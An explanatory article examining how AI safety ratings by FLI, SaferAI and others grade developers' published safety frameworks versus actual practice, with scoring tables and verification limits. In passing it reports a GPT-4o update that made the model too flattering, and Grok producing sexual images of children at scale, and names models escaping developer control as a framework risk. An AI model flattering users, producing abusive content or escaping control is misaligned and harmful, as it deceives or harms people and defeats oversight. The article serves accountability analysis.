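# Do AI safety ratings reward well-written frameworks or well-followed ones?

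## What are AI safety ratings, and what do they grade?

AI safety ratings are grades or scores that outside organisations give companies developing advanced AI for how well they manage the dangers of their products. Nonprofits and university researchers produce most of these ratings. The companies they grade include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The result is usually a table with a letter or percentage for each company. Raters have no right to inspect a company, so they mostly grade text that companies publish about themselves, including policies, reports on new models and answers to questionnaires. A rating that rests mainly on such texts is a document-based rating.

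### Safety frameworks

The most important of these texts is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The risks are mostly catastrophic, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks or escaping its developer's control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

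*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking to divide what a safety framework should contain into four parts. In risk identification, the company names the dangers it will watch for, explains how it will look for dangers nobody has named yet, and works out how each could lead to harm. In risk analysis and evaluation, it states how much risk it will accept and turns that into thresholds, which are measurable signs that a model has become dangerous. It pairs each threshold with a standard that the safeguards must meet once a model reaches the threshold. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, such as security against theft of the model or filters against misuse. Governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the company tells outsiders.

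Suppose a developer writes: "If our tests show that a model can help a person without laboratory training make a dangerous virus, we will not release it until outside specialists have spent 200 hours trying and failing to bypass its safeguards and get that help. Our chief risk officer will sign the decision and publish the reasons." The virus is the identified risk, and the test result is the threshold. The safeguards have to withstand 200 hours of attack, and the officer's signature is the governance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls promises like this "if-then commitments" and treats them as a key part of the frameworks.

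Real commitments are usually less definite. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, such as pausing development. Some frameworks leave out whole elements. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had some provision for accountability.

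### The Seoul commitments

Frameworks spread because sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, brokered by Britain and South Korea, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The terms appear in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Companies without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework would state the point at which the company would find a severe risk intolerable, and the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that point.

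Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published nothing similar, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, are harder to classify. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the frameworks, records that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

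Anyone can identify the six defaulters online, because they had promised to publish a document. It is much harder to find out whether the other twelve do what they wrote, and the Seoul text did little to help. The signatories undertook to develop their models responsibly and, in the wording reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". But a framework is largely a plan, so publishing one doesn't show that a company has carried it out. California and the European Union have since built frameworks into their regulation of the largest developers, so the documents now matter to more people than the summit's hosts.

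### The main ratings

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The index appears twice a year and is now in its fourth edition. Seven outside experts grade nine companies in six domains. One domain is safety frameworks, and the others range from whistleblower protection to the record of incidents. Some of the evidence comes from tests of the companies' models.

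SaferAI, the research nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, currently scores companies only on their frameworks, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries. It last updated its ratings in July 2026.

Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone, listing things AI companies should do for safety and scoring companies against that list. He has not updated it since September 2025. He had some reservations about his percentage scores. When he relaunched the site, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he saw it mostly as "a collection of information", though he defended the numbers in the comments as much better than nothing.

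The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, grades disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. A high score means that a company is open, but what it discloses may be alarming or may not concern severe risk. IBM, which answered the Seoul pledge with a summary of its existing practices, came first in 2025 with 95 points.

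Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a new index that tests the models themselves. It scores how reliably each model refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. A developer can't raise this score by writing a better framework, but the score also doesn't show whether the developer ran the tests it promised or who signed off on the release.

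### Readers and aims

Raters write for a mixed audience. Stelling and colleagues list regulators looking for gaps in the rules, investors who want to know their exposure, businesses that build on the models and may inherit the liability, and campaigners. Wan and colleagues add journalists and consumers. The press has taken an interest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding in FLI's July 2026 edition that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, wrote that no technology company would want to show off its grades from the previous edition. Some of the companies take notice too. Five of the nine answered FLI's questionnaire for the 2026 edition, although xAI, which had answered before, did not.

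The makers hope that public attention to the ratings will change companies' behaviour. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Comparison also makes it harder for companies to call a measure impractical once a rival has committed to it. But ratings can only have these effects if people notice them. Stein-Perlman wanted attention for AI Lab Watch, but he admitted in the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that some weeks before the launch he had concluded he was not on course to get it.

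FLI says its Index assesses how responsibly companies develop and deploy their systems, but most of its evidence about their conduct is still text.

### Promises, reports and confirmed facts

The invented commitment about viruses illustrates three kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. The promise of 200 hours of attack by outside specialists is stated policy, which is what the company says it will do. When the model comes out, the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, and states there that the specialists spent 212 hours and failed. That is self-reported practice, which is what the company says it has done. Practice is confirmed only when somebody else has checked it, such as an auditor who has read the testers' logs and interviewed the testers. A document-based rating mainly assesses stated policy and self-reported practice.

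A separate distinction is between a commitment's adequacy and the company's adherence to it. Adequacy is whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low, for example whether 200 hours are enough. Adherence is whether the company does what it wrote, for example whether the specialists really put in the 200 hours. A company can keep a worthless promise perfectly. It can even improve its adherence by weakening the promise, because a promise to pause "if competitors do the same" is much easier to keep than an unconditional one. FLI's reviewers complained of moving goalposts when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta softened their pledges, and some of the new versions do depend on what competitors do. On the reviewers' view, these changes made the pledges less adequate, but they are not breaches, so a check of adherence to the new text would not detect them.

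Adequacy is hard to judge from a document. A company might define a threshold clearly, and score well for it, but set it so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. Stelling and colleagues say their method cannot detect this. Adherence is even harder to judge. Suppose there are two developers, Alder and Birch. Alder has published the commitment about viruses, including the threshold, the 200 hours and the chief risk officer. When a rival announces a launch date, Alder gives the specialists only a weekend, releases the model and doesn't disclose the shortened testing. Birch's framework is two pages of generalities, but its staff hold back every new model for a month while specialists attack it, and they have twice stopped a launch. Nobody outside Birch knows this, so a rater who has only the two frameworks will rate Alder much higher.

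Real cases exist, though they are less clear-cut. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Google's information security may be an example of the opposite problem, good practice that a rating misses. A reader of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* remarked that Google protects its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but replied that he could find no objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it. They may both have been wrong about Google, but the scorecard had no way to show whether they were.

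A low score for Birch is still defensible as a judgement on its framework. Birch's month of testing is an unwritten practice that binds nobody, so a new chief executive could abolish it without any outsider knowing. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria for things they think companies ought to document publicly. They accept that firm commitments may expose a company to liability, because the documents are meant to hold companies accountable. But the score is misleading if a reader takes it as a judgement on the company as a whole.

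### How little anyone has checked

The question is whether AI safety ratings reward companies like Alder for good drafting more than companies like Birch for good conduct. This would matter less if companies that write careful frameworks also tended to follow them, because raters could then use the text as an easy and adequate stand-in for practice. The Future of Life Institute is doubtful, and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". However, its evidence is a contrast between what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how their companies behave in the market and towards legislators, so it bears on speeches more than on frameworks.

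There is little direct evidence on whether developers follow their own frameworks. Bengio and colleagues, whose review drew on more than a hundred experts, report that outside assessment of compliance is still limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist. They cite a study which found that AI companies fulfilled some earlier voluntary commitments more than others, and they expect adherence to vary between companies as well. They also identify gaps in the evidence on how far companies meet their commitments, what stops them from doing so, and how they fit the frameworks into their wider risk management.

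One of the reasons Bengio and colleagues gave in February 2026 may soon need revising. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Whether raters can use the auditors' findings will depend on what the auditors examine and how much they are allowed to publish.

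## How does a rating turn published documents into a score?

SaferAI and FLI both start from what companies publish, but they turn it into a score differently. SaferAI splits each safety framework into dozens of small criteria, scores each one and combines the scores using fixed weights. FLI gives a panel of experts a file of evidence on each company and asks them for letter grades. A company's SaferAI score therefore depends entirely on the wording of one document. Its FLI grade depends mostly on the company's own texts, but also on things it didn't write, such as test results and lawsuits.

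### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues marked the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria of their own, giving 780 marks in total. Each criterion has a short checklist of what a good framework would contain, and each mark is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework never mentions the topic, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because it matters more to separate no mention from a passing mention than to make fine distinctions in the middle.

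The four parts of a framework (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance) each count for a quarter of the total. Within each part the weights vary, because Stelling and colleagues judged some criteria more important than others. One criterion is whether the company has a policy of putting development on hold when its safeguards fall short. This makes up 20% of a group of criteria, the group makes up 65% of risk analysis and evaluation, and that part makes up 25% of the total:

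0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325

So a perfect promise to pause is worth 3.25 points out of 100. A board committee that oversees decisions about risk is worth 2.5.

One researcher gave the first marks for governance, another gave the rest, and two more checked all the marks for consistency. They published their reasons for each mark in more than 100,000 words of commentary, with quotations from the framework so that readers can check any mark they think is unfair.

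| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
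| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

These percentages look worse than they are because the criteria come from industries that have managed risk for decades. For example, all twelve companies got 0% on a criterion that gives full marks only if a company states the risk it accepts as a probability multiplied by a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage.

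A fairer yardstick is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing clause for each criterion, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. They put it at 54% in their summary and 51% in their conclusion, because they give the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation as 39% in one place and 28% in another. Their detailed marks and weights work out at 39%, so 54% is probably right. Anthropic scores a little under two thirds of that ceiling, and the median company scores a third of it.

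G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. This is a conflict of interest, although G42's marks come with quotations and reasons, like the other companies' marks. It also suggests that a company can score well by taking advice from people who know what the markers look for. The score doesn't show whether G42 manages risk better than Google DeepMind.

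The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The table predates SaferAI's July 2026 update, so it is a better guide to the method than to where the companies stand now.

### "May consider" and "will"

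Stelling and colleagues give lower marks for discretionary wording. Suppose a developer writes, "If our safeguards fall short of the required standard, we may consider pausing development." On the published scale, this would probably get 25% on the pausing criterion, because it names the right action but doesn't commit the company to it. If the developer wrote "will pause" instead of "may consider pausing", the mark would probably rise to 50%. OpenAI got 50% for committing to "halt further development" at its highest capability level without saying what would happen to models already in use.

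The edit adds 25 points on a criterion with a weight of 0.0325, so the total rises by about 0.8 points. This is a small change, but only one point separates Anthropic from OpenAI at the top of the table. Hedging is also rarely confined to one sentence. If a lawyer softened every clause in a framework, so that each mark fell from 50% to 25%, the company's score would halve without any change in how its staff work.

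SaferAI lowered its marks for Google DeepMind and xAI after both companies weakened the wording of their published commitments. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) "will be updated" through further testing. In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues accept that the edits may not reflect any change in practice, because a company can strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes.

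Raters still have a good reason to mark hedges down. A company that says it "may consider" pausing can't break that promise, even if nobody there ever considers it. A company that says it "will" pause can, so outsiders can hold it to its word. Firm wording also now carries slightly more financial risk, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If breaking a firm promise costs money, making one is slightly better evidence of a company's intentions. Without enforcement, a company can write "will" as easily as "may", and a rater can't tell from the wording whether the promise is sincere.

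Applying the rule also takes judgment. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% on the pausing criterion, tied with three other companies for the highest score, although xAI promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". They call this commitment heavily hedged, but they scored it the same as OpenAI's firmer one. They also admit that reasonable people could disagree about where partial treatment ends and moderate treatment begins. On this criterion, a one-step disagreement would change the total as much as replacing "may consider" with "will".

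### Why SaferAI reads only frameworks

SaferAI based its first ratings, in 2024, on everything that companies published, including system cards and research papers, and gave marks out of five. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, it described those ratings as a way to assess developers' "implementation" of adequate risk management. Stelling and colleagues cite permanence, fairness and consistency as reasons for later narrowing the scope to frameworks.

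According to the argument from permanence, a framework commits a company to keep doing something, while a system card or a paper may record something it did once. Its example is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to discover dangers that nobody has listed yet. Anthropic described this practice in a 2022 paper, but if the current framework doesn't mention it, a marker can't tell whether Anthropic still does it.

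A system card published last month is better evidence of what a company does now than a clause it has never had to apply, and a series of system cards would show whether a practice had continued. The worry is fair for a paper from 2022. Frameworks are also less permanent than the argument requires. Google DeepMind and xAI rewrote theirs while SaferAI was rating them, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with other companies' revisions that came without a change log or a clear reason.

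Some companies publish far more than others, so a rater who gave credit for all of it would unfairly favour the largest. Reading one document from each company seems to help the smaller ones. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

But within a framework, writing more about a topic still raises the score. Amazon got the top mark for protecting its models against theft, 74%, after describing its security in nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI got 0%, having written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Perhaps xAI's security is worse, but it would have got the same mark for that sentence even if its security were excellent.

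Stelling and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation for the smaller companies' success. A company with weaker models may face less pressure to carry out what it has written, so it can make ambitious promises more easily. If a developer doesn't expect to build a model capable of helping with biological weapons, it can promise severe restrictions on such a model without giving anything up. Limiting the rating to frameworks removes the advantage of publishing a lot, but it favours companies that are unlikely to have to act on their promises.

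The argument from consistency is more persuasive. System cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company, so it is hard to mark them all by the same standard. Stelling and colleagues had to make hundreds of marks comparable, and they acknowledge that they gave up breadth for rigour. But some of the variation they excluded is what a reader would want to know. If a developer tests one model for months and the next for a weekend, the difference may appear in its system cards but won't appear in its framework. They mention xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card as a limitation of their method, and xAI's score is the same as if it had published one.

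These reasons justify rating frameworks separately, but such a rating doesn't measure how companies manage risk. The earlier ratings, though inconsistent, came closer to measuring that.

### Good and bad promises get the same mark

Stelling and colleagues concede that their criteria test whether a process exists, not how good it is. For example, one criterion is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most harm it is willing to risk. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster could therefore be well over xAI's threshold and still far below OpenAI's, yet both companies got 50%. On a related criterion about attaching probabilities to such harms, OpenAI got 10% and xAI got 0%.

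No real company got more than 10% for stating a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse. Alder, the invented developer that promised 200 hours of attack by outside specialists, would therefore probably lead the field on that criterion, and it would do just as well if it had promised 20 hours.

SaferAI tries to assess adequacy in some of its criteria. One gives credit for showing that the thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below the level the company accepts, and another for proof that the safeguards against misuse work. On some criteria, companies can also get full marks by having outsiders verify their measures, even if they describe those measures poorly. But all of this has to appear in the framework. A company gets credit for writing that an outside expert will check its safeguards, and the marker doesn't find out whether the check happened.

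The description of the scale hides this limit. To get 50%, a company should show "evidence of partial implementation", and at 90% its implementation should appear "complete, robust, and mature". A marker who has only the framework can judge how completely it describes the measures, but not whether anyone has implemented them. The scale's wording has misled at least one news outlet. In *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Semafor reported that 100% means a company has implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. The headline presents a finding about documents as a finding about practice. That claim about practice may well be true, but SaferAI's marks can't establish it.

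### FLI's seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) relies on reviewers' judgement rather than a checklist like SaferAI's. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped the indicators into six domains, and sent the files to seven reviewers on 3 June. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Each reviewer reads the evidence in a domain and gives every company one letter grade for the whole domain, without marking individual indicators.

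FLI sets no fixed weights within a domain. One reviewer could base a grade for current harms mainly on benchmark results, and another mainly on deaths that families blame on chatbots. FLI wanted its experts to be free to emphasise what they thought most critical, and acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't trace a company's letter grade back to particular evidence, whereas they can with a SaferAI mark.

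FLI converts each letter grade into a number: 4 for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C, 1 for a D and 0 for an F. A plus adds about 0.3 and a minus subtracts the same amount. FLI then averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
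|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
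| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The six domains count equally, so a change of one full grade in a domain, such as from a C to a B, changes the overall score by one sixth of a point, or about 0.17. A company therefore can't earn a high overall score on its framework alone. A company with an A+ (4.3) for its framework and an F (0) in every other domain would score 4.3 ÷ 6, or about 0.72, which is a D-.

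Small differences can still change the letter grade. FLI lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in its text. The C is probably right, because FLI seems to round down. It gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+, although that score is closer to a B-. If the C is right, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. In a domain graded by six reviewers, a single reviewer giving OpenAI one full grade more would have raised its overall score by 1 ÷ 36, or about 0.03, which is enough for a C+.

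FLI's domain for safety frameworks is not independent of SaferAI's rating. FLI's reviewers do all the grading, but FLI uses SaferAI's list of indicators, and SaferAI supplied the evidence behind SaferAI's own assessment. If the two organisations agree that a company has a good framework, that is partly because they read much of the same evidence. FLI's reviewers can still weigh it differently from SaferAI. They gave Anthropic a B- for its framework while complaining that its retreat from pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

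### Policy, self-report and observation in FLI's index

FLI's definitions of the 37 indicators in its index allow a rough sorting into stated policy, self-reported practice and what outsiders can observe. This sorting indicates how much of the index rests on companies' own texts.

| Domain | Stated policy | Self-reported practice | Observed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 |
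| Current harms | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 14 | 10 |

The thirteen indicators of stated policy include the four for frameworks, two for whistleblowing policies, and several for signing codes or endorsing statements. Self-reported practice covers most of what companies put in system cards, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, along with measures like watermarking. The ten indicators that outsiders can observe are safety incidents, military use, the treatment of whistleblowers, published safety research, lobbying, whether the company answered FLI's survey, and four sets of benchmark results.

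Some of these placements are debatable, but the overall picture is fairly stable. Outside testers sometimes publish their own findings, for example, and anyone can look up the terms of a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws). If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, which they don't have to do, stated policy would make up a little over 40% of the overall grade, self-reported practice a little over a third, and outside observation just under a quarter. Counting all three external testing indicators as outside observation would raise its share to about 31%. Stated policy has a larger share than its thirteen indicators suggest because the four framework indicators make up a whole domain, while the ten for information sharing split one.

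FLI's index is based on documents, but less completely than SaferAI's rating. The safety frameworks domain is the only one meant to grade policy text alone, and even there Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, got some credit for their safety teams and for signing commitments. In the risk assessment domain, FLI aims to grade "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". That is closer to grading conduct, but FLI can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

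Self-reports can still be informative, particularly when they don't flatter the company. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which left the risks of that period largely unexamined. No framework would have revealed this. OpenAI was also the only company to explain how its external tests related to internal use. Reviewers criticised the delay but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

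Outside observation matters most in the current harms domain, where it accounts for six of the nine indicators. The effect is clearest for xAI, which finished below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud even though it has published a framework and they have not. Reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. If xAI had received a C- in that domain, as the two Chinese companies did, it would have been roughly level with them overall. FLI added the indicators for safety incidents and military use in this edition, so the index now takes more account of events.

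When grading Meta's governance, reviewers found its whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from disparaging it. They could do this because FLI has separate indicators for the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and for how it has treated people who speak up.

FLI has no similar pair for safety frameworks. None of its 37 indicators measures whether a company followed its own framework. The closest covers the Seoul commitments. FLI describes it as measuring "adherence to voluntary pledges", but the pledge was to develop a framework, so a company that published one and then ignored it would satisfy the indicator. A reviewer who knew of a breach could still take it into account because there are no fixed weights, but the index doesn't require anyone to look for breaches.

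### Grading disclosure as disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition appeared in December 2025, also grades companies on what they publish, but publishing is the behavior it sets out to measure. For example, a company earns points for revealing how much computing power it used to train a model. A framework rating can instead give a company credit for a promise to pause that it may not keep. The Transparency Index avoids this main weakness of framework ratings, but it answers a narrower question.

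## What can an outside rater see of what a company does?

Outside raters can read what a company publishes and try out the models it has released, but they see little of its internal work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 sources of information that a reviewer could use to check whether a company follows its framework, and rates how confidential each one is. Only two are public: the company's own output, such as system cards and blog posts, and access to its models through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use them. For nearly everything else, a rater would need the company's help.

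### Four kinds of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the sources into four kinds. Structural information describes how a company intends to govern itself, and procedural information describes how it puts those intentions into effect. Operational information comes from watching or questioning staff as they work, and technical information comes from the models and the systems around them. The table shows how many sources of each kind there are at each level of confidentiality.

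| Kind of information | Public | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Procedural | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Operational | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Technical | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

Safety frameworks, like most of the other texts that raters read, are structural information. A survey can add a company's internal policies. Meta, for example, told FLI about a whistleblowing policy that it summarises in public but doesn't publish. Board minutes stay hidden, so an outsider can't tell whether directors debated a risky launch or heard about it afterwards. Homewood and colleagues warn that even a reviewer with all the structural sources, including minutes, could give only limited assurance that a company complies.

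Information about procedures is harder to get. If the invented developer Alder had kept its promise of 200 hours of testing, the proof would be in its internal test reports and in the email in which the chief risk officer approved the release. A survey can establish only that a company says a procedure exists. Z.ai, which has no published framework, told FLI that it had held a live emergency drill within the past year and had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours. It may resemble Birch, the invented company with good habits and poor paperwork, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI also said that it could withdraw a model quickly, and cited a withdrawal that its users could see for themselves, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

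Almost no operational information reaches the public unless an employee, a court case or a journalist reveals it. A survey can add a few facts. Two companies told FLI that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to their model before release was between two and three weeks. But the answers don't show whether the testers had enough time, or whether managers pressed them to finish. Each company fills in the survey itself, so FLI doesn't hear from the staff who ran the tests.

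Access to technical information is the most uneven. Anyone can test a released model, but not the versions that staff used before release. The company keeps its logs, monitoring data and full test results private, and publishes selected results in system cards. According to FLI's survey, OpenAI and Meta gave at least some outside testers a version of the model without its usual training to refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind switched off the safety filters relevant to each tester's work.

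### What FLI's survey can and can't establish

On 20 April 2026, FLI emailed companies its latest survey, which has 34 questions, mostly multiple choice. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Companies can skip questions, and FLI asks them to leave out anything confidential because it publishes the answers. The survey can therefore reveal facts that a company had no reason to publish, but not facts that it wants to keep secret. Five companies replied, the same number as for the previous edition. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) presented the earlier five replies as a win for transparency.

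Only one question covers how far a company has put its safety framework into effect. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said that implementation was in progress. Companies that chose "substantially" were asked to list what was missing, and neither did. These answers are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because each one judged itself against its own framework, and a company that has promised less can finish sooner. OpenAI's answer could mean that it is behind the others or only that it was more candid.

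A survey can also reveal what a company's published documents leave out. FLI asked each company whether the model version it released was the one that went through its final safety tests. Google DeepMind ticked the option for companies that had changed the model after testing and described all the changes in their documentation. But the company wrote in its comment that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called very minor. The comment contradicts the ticked box, at least for that model, and a rater with only the card would not have known about the changes. FLI's appendix prints the same answer under OpenAI, apparently by mistake, so OpenAI's own answer is unknown.

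The survey also covers the independence of outside testers, which is often unclear from published reports. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. OpenAI told FLI that it had no financial ties to METR or to the American and British government institutes that test models. It did not say the same of Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, three private organisations that also tested its model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what their own cards include about outside testers' findings.

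The Future of Life Institute calls having to take companies' reports on trust a significant limitation given the stakes, and it has difficulty distinguishing a company that does little from one that does more but discloses little of it. Publishing companies' answers gives them some reason to be accurate, because a former employee could contradict a false one. This safeguard is weak when only a few people know the facts and all of them have signed confidentiality agreements.

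### Three commitments, from visible to hidden

If a company promises to publish a system card by the day it releases a model, an outsider can check by comparing two dates. Anyone could tell this way that xAI had released Grok 4 without a card. But in one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company promises that a model's evaluations and risk classification "will be shared publicly", with exceptions for security hazards and commercially sensitive information, and the company decides what falls under those exceptions. A company may also decide which releases count. Google DeepMind told FLI that it considered Gemini 3.0 Pro its last new flagship model for the purposes of its framework, although it had since released 3.1 Pro.

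Cards can also change after release. OpenAI keeps a dated log of revisions to its card for GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. A public log is good practice, but a rater who wants to know what the company disclosed on release day needs a copy of the card from that day. Even then, the dates confirm only that the company published a card, and the card's account of the tests is still self-reported practice.

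A promise to secure model weights is much harder to check. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Companies describe their security in general terms, and some hold certificates, such as Anthropic's for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. A certificate is better evidence than a promise, but it doesn't show that a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service. The lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence, because a company might not have noticed a theft or might not want to announce it. FLI says it cannot assess spending on weight security, and looks instead at how companies assess the cyber risks of their models. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a post about OpenAI's product of that name, Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own "High"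 security standard. He added that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside" anyway.

An outside rater can't test a company's promise to halt if a model crosses a danger threshold until a model crosses it and the company says so. In 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. SecurityBrief Asia, a trade publication, reported that development would continue under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold and announced its release with stronger protections.

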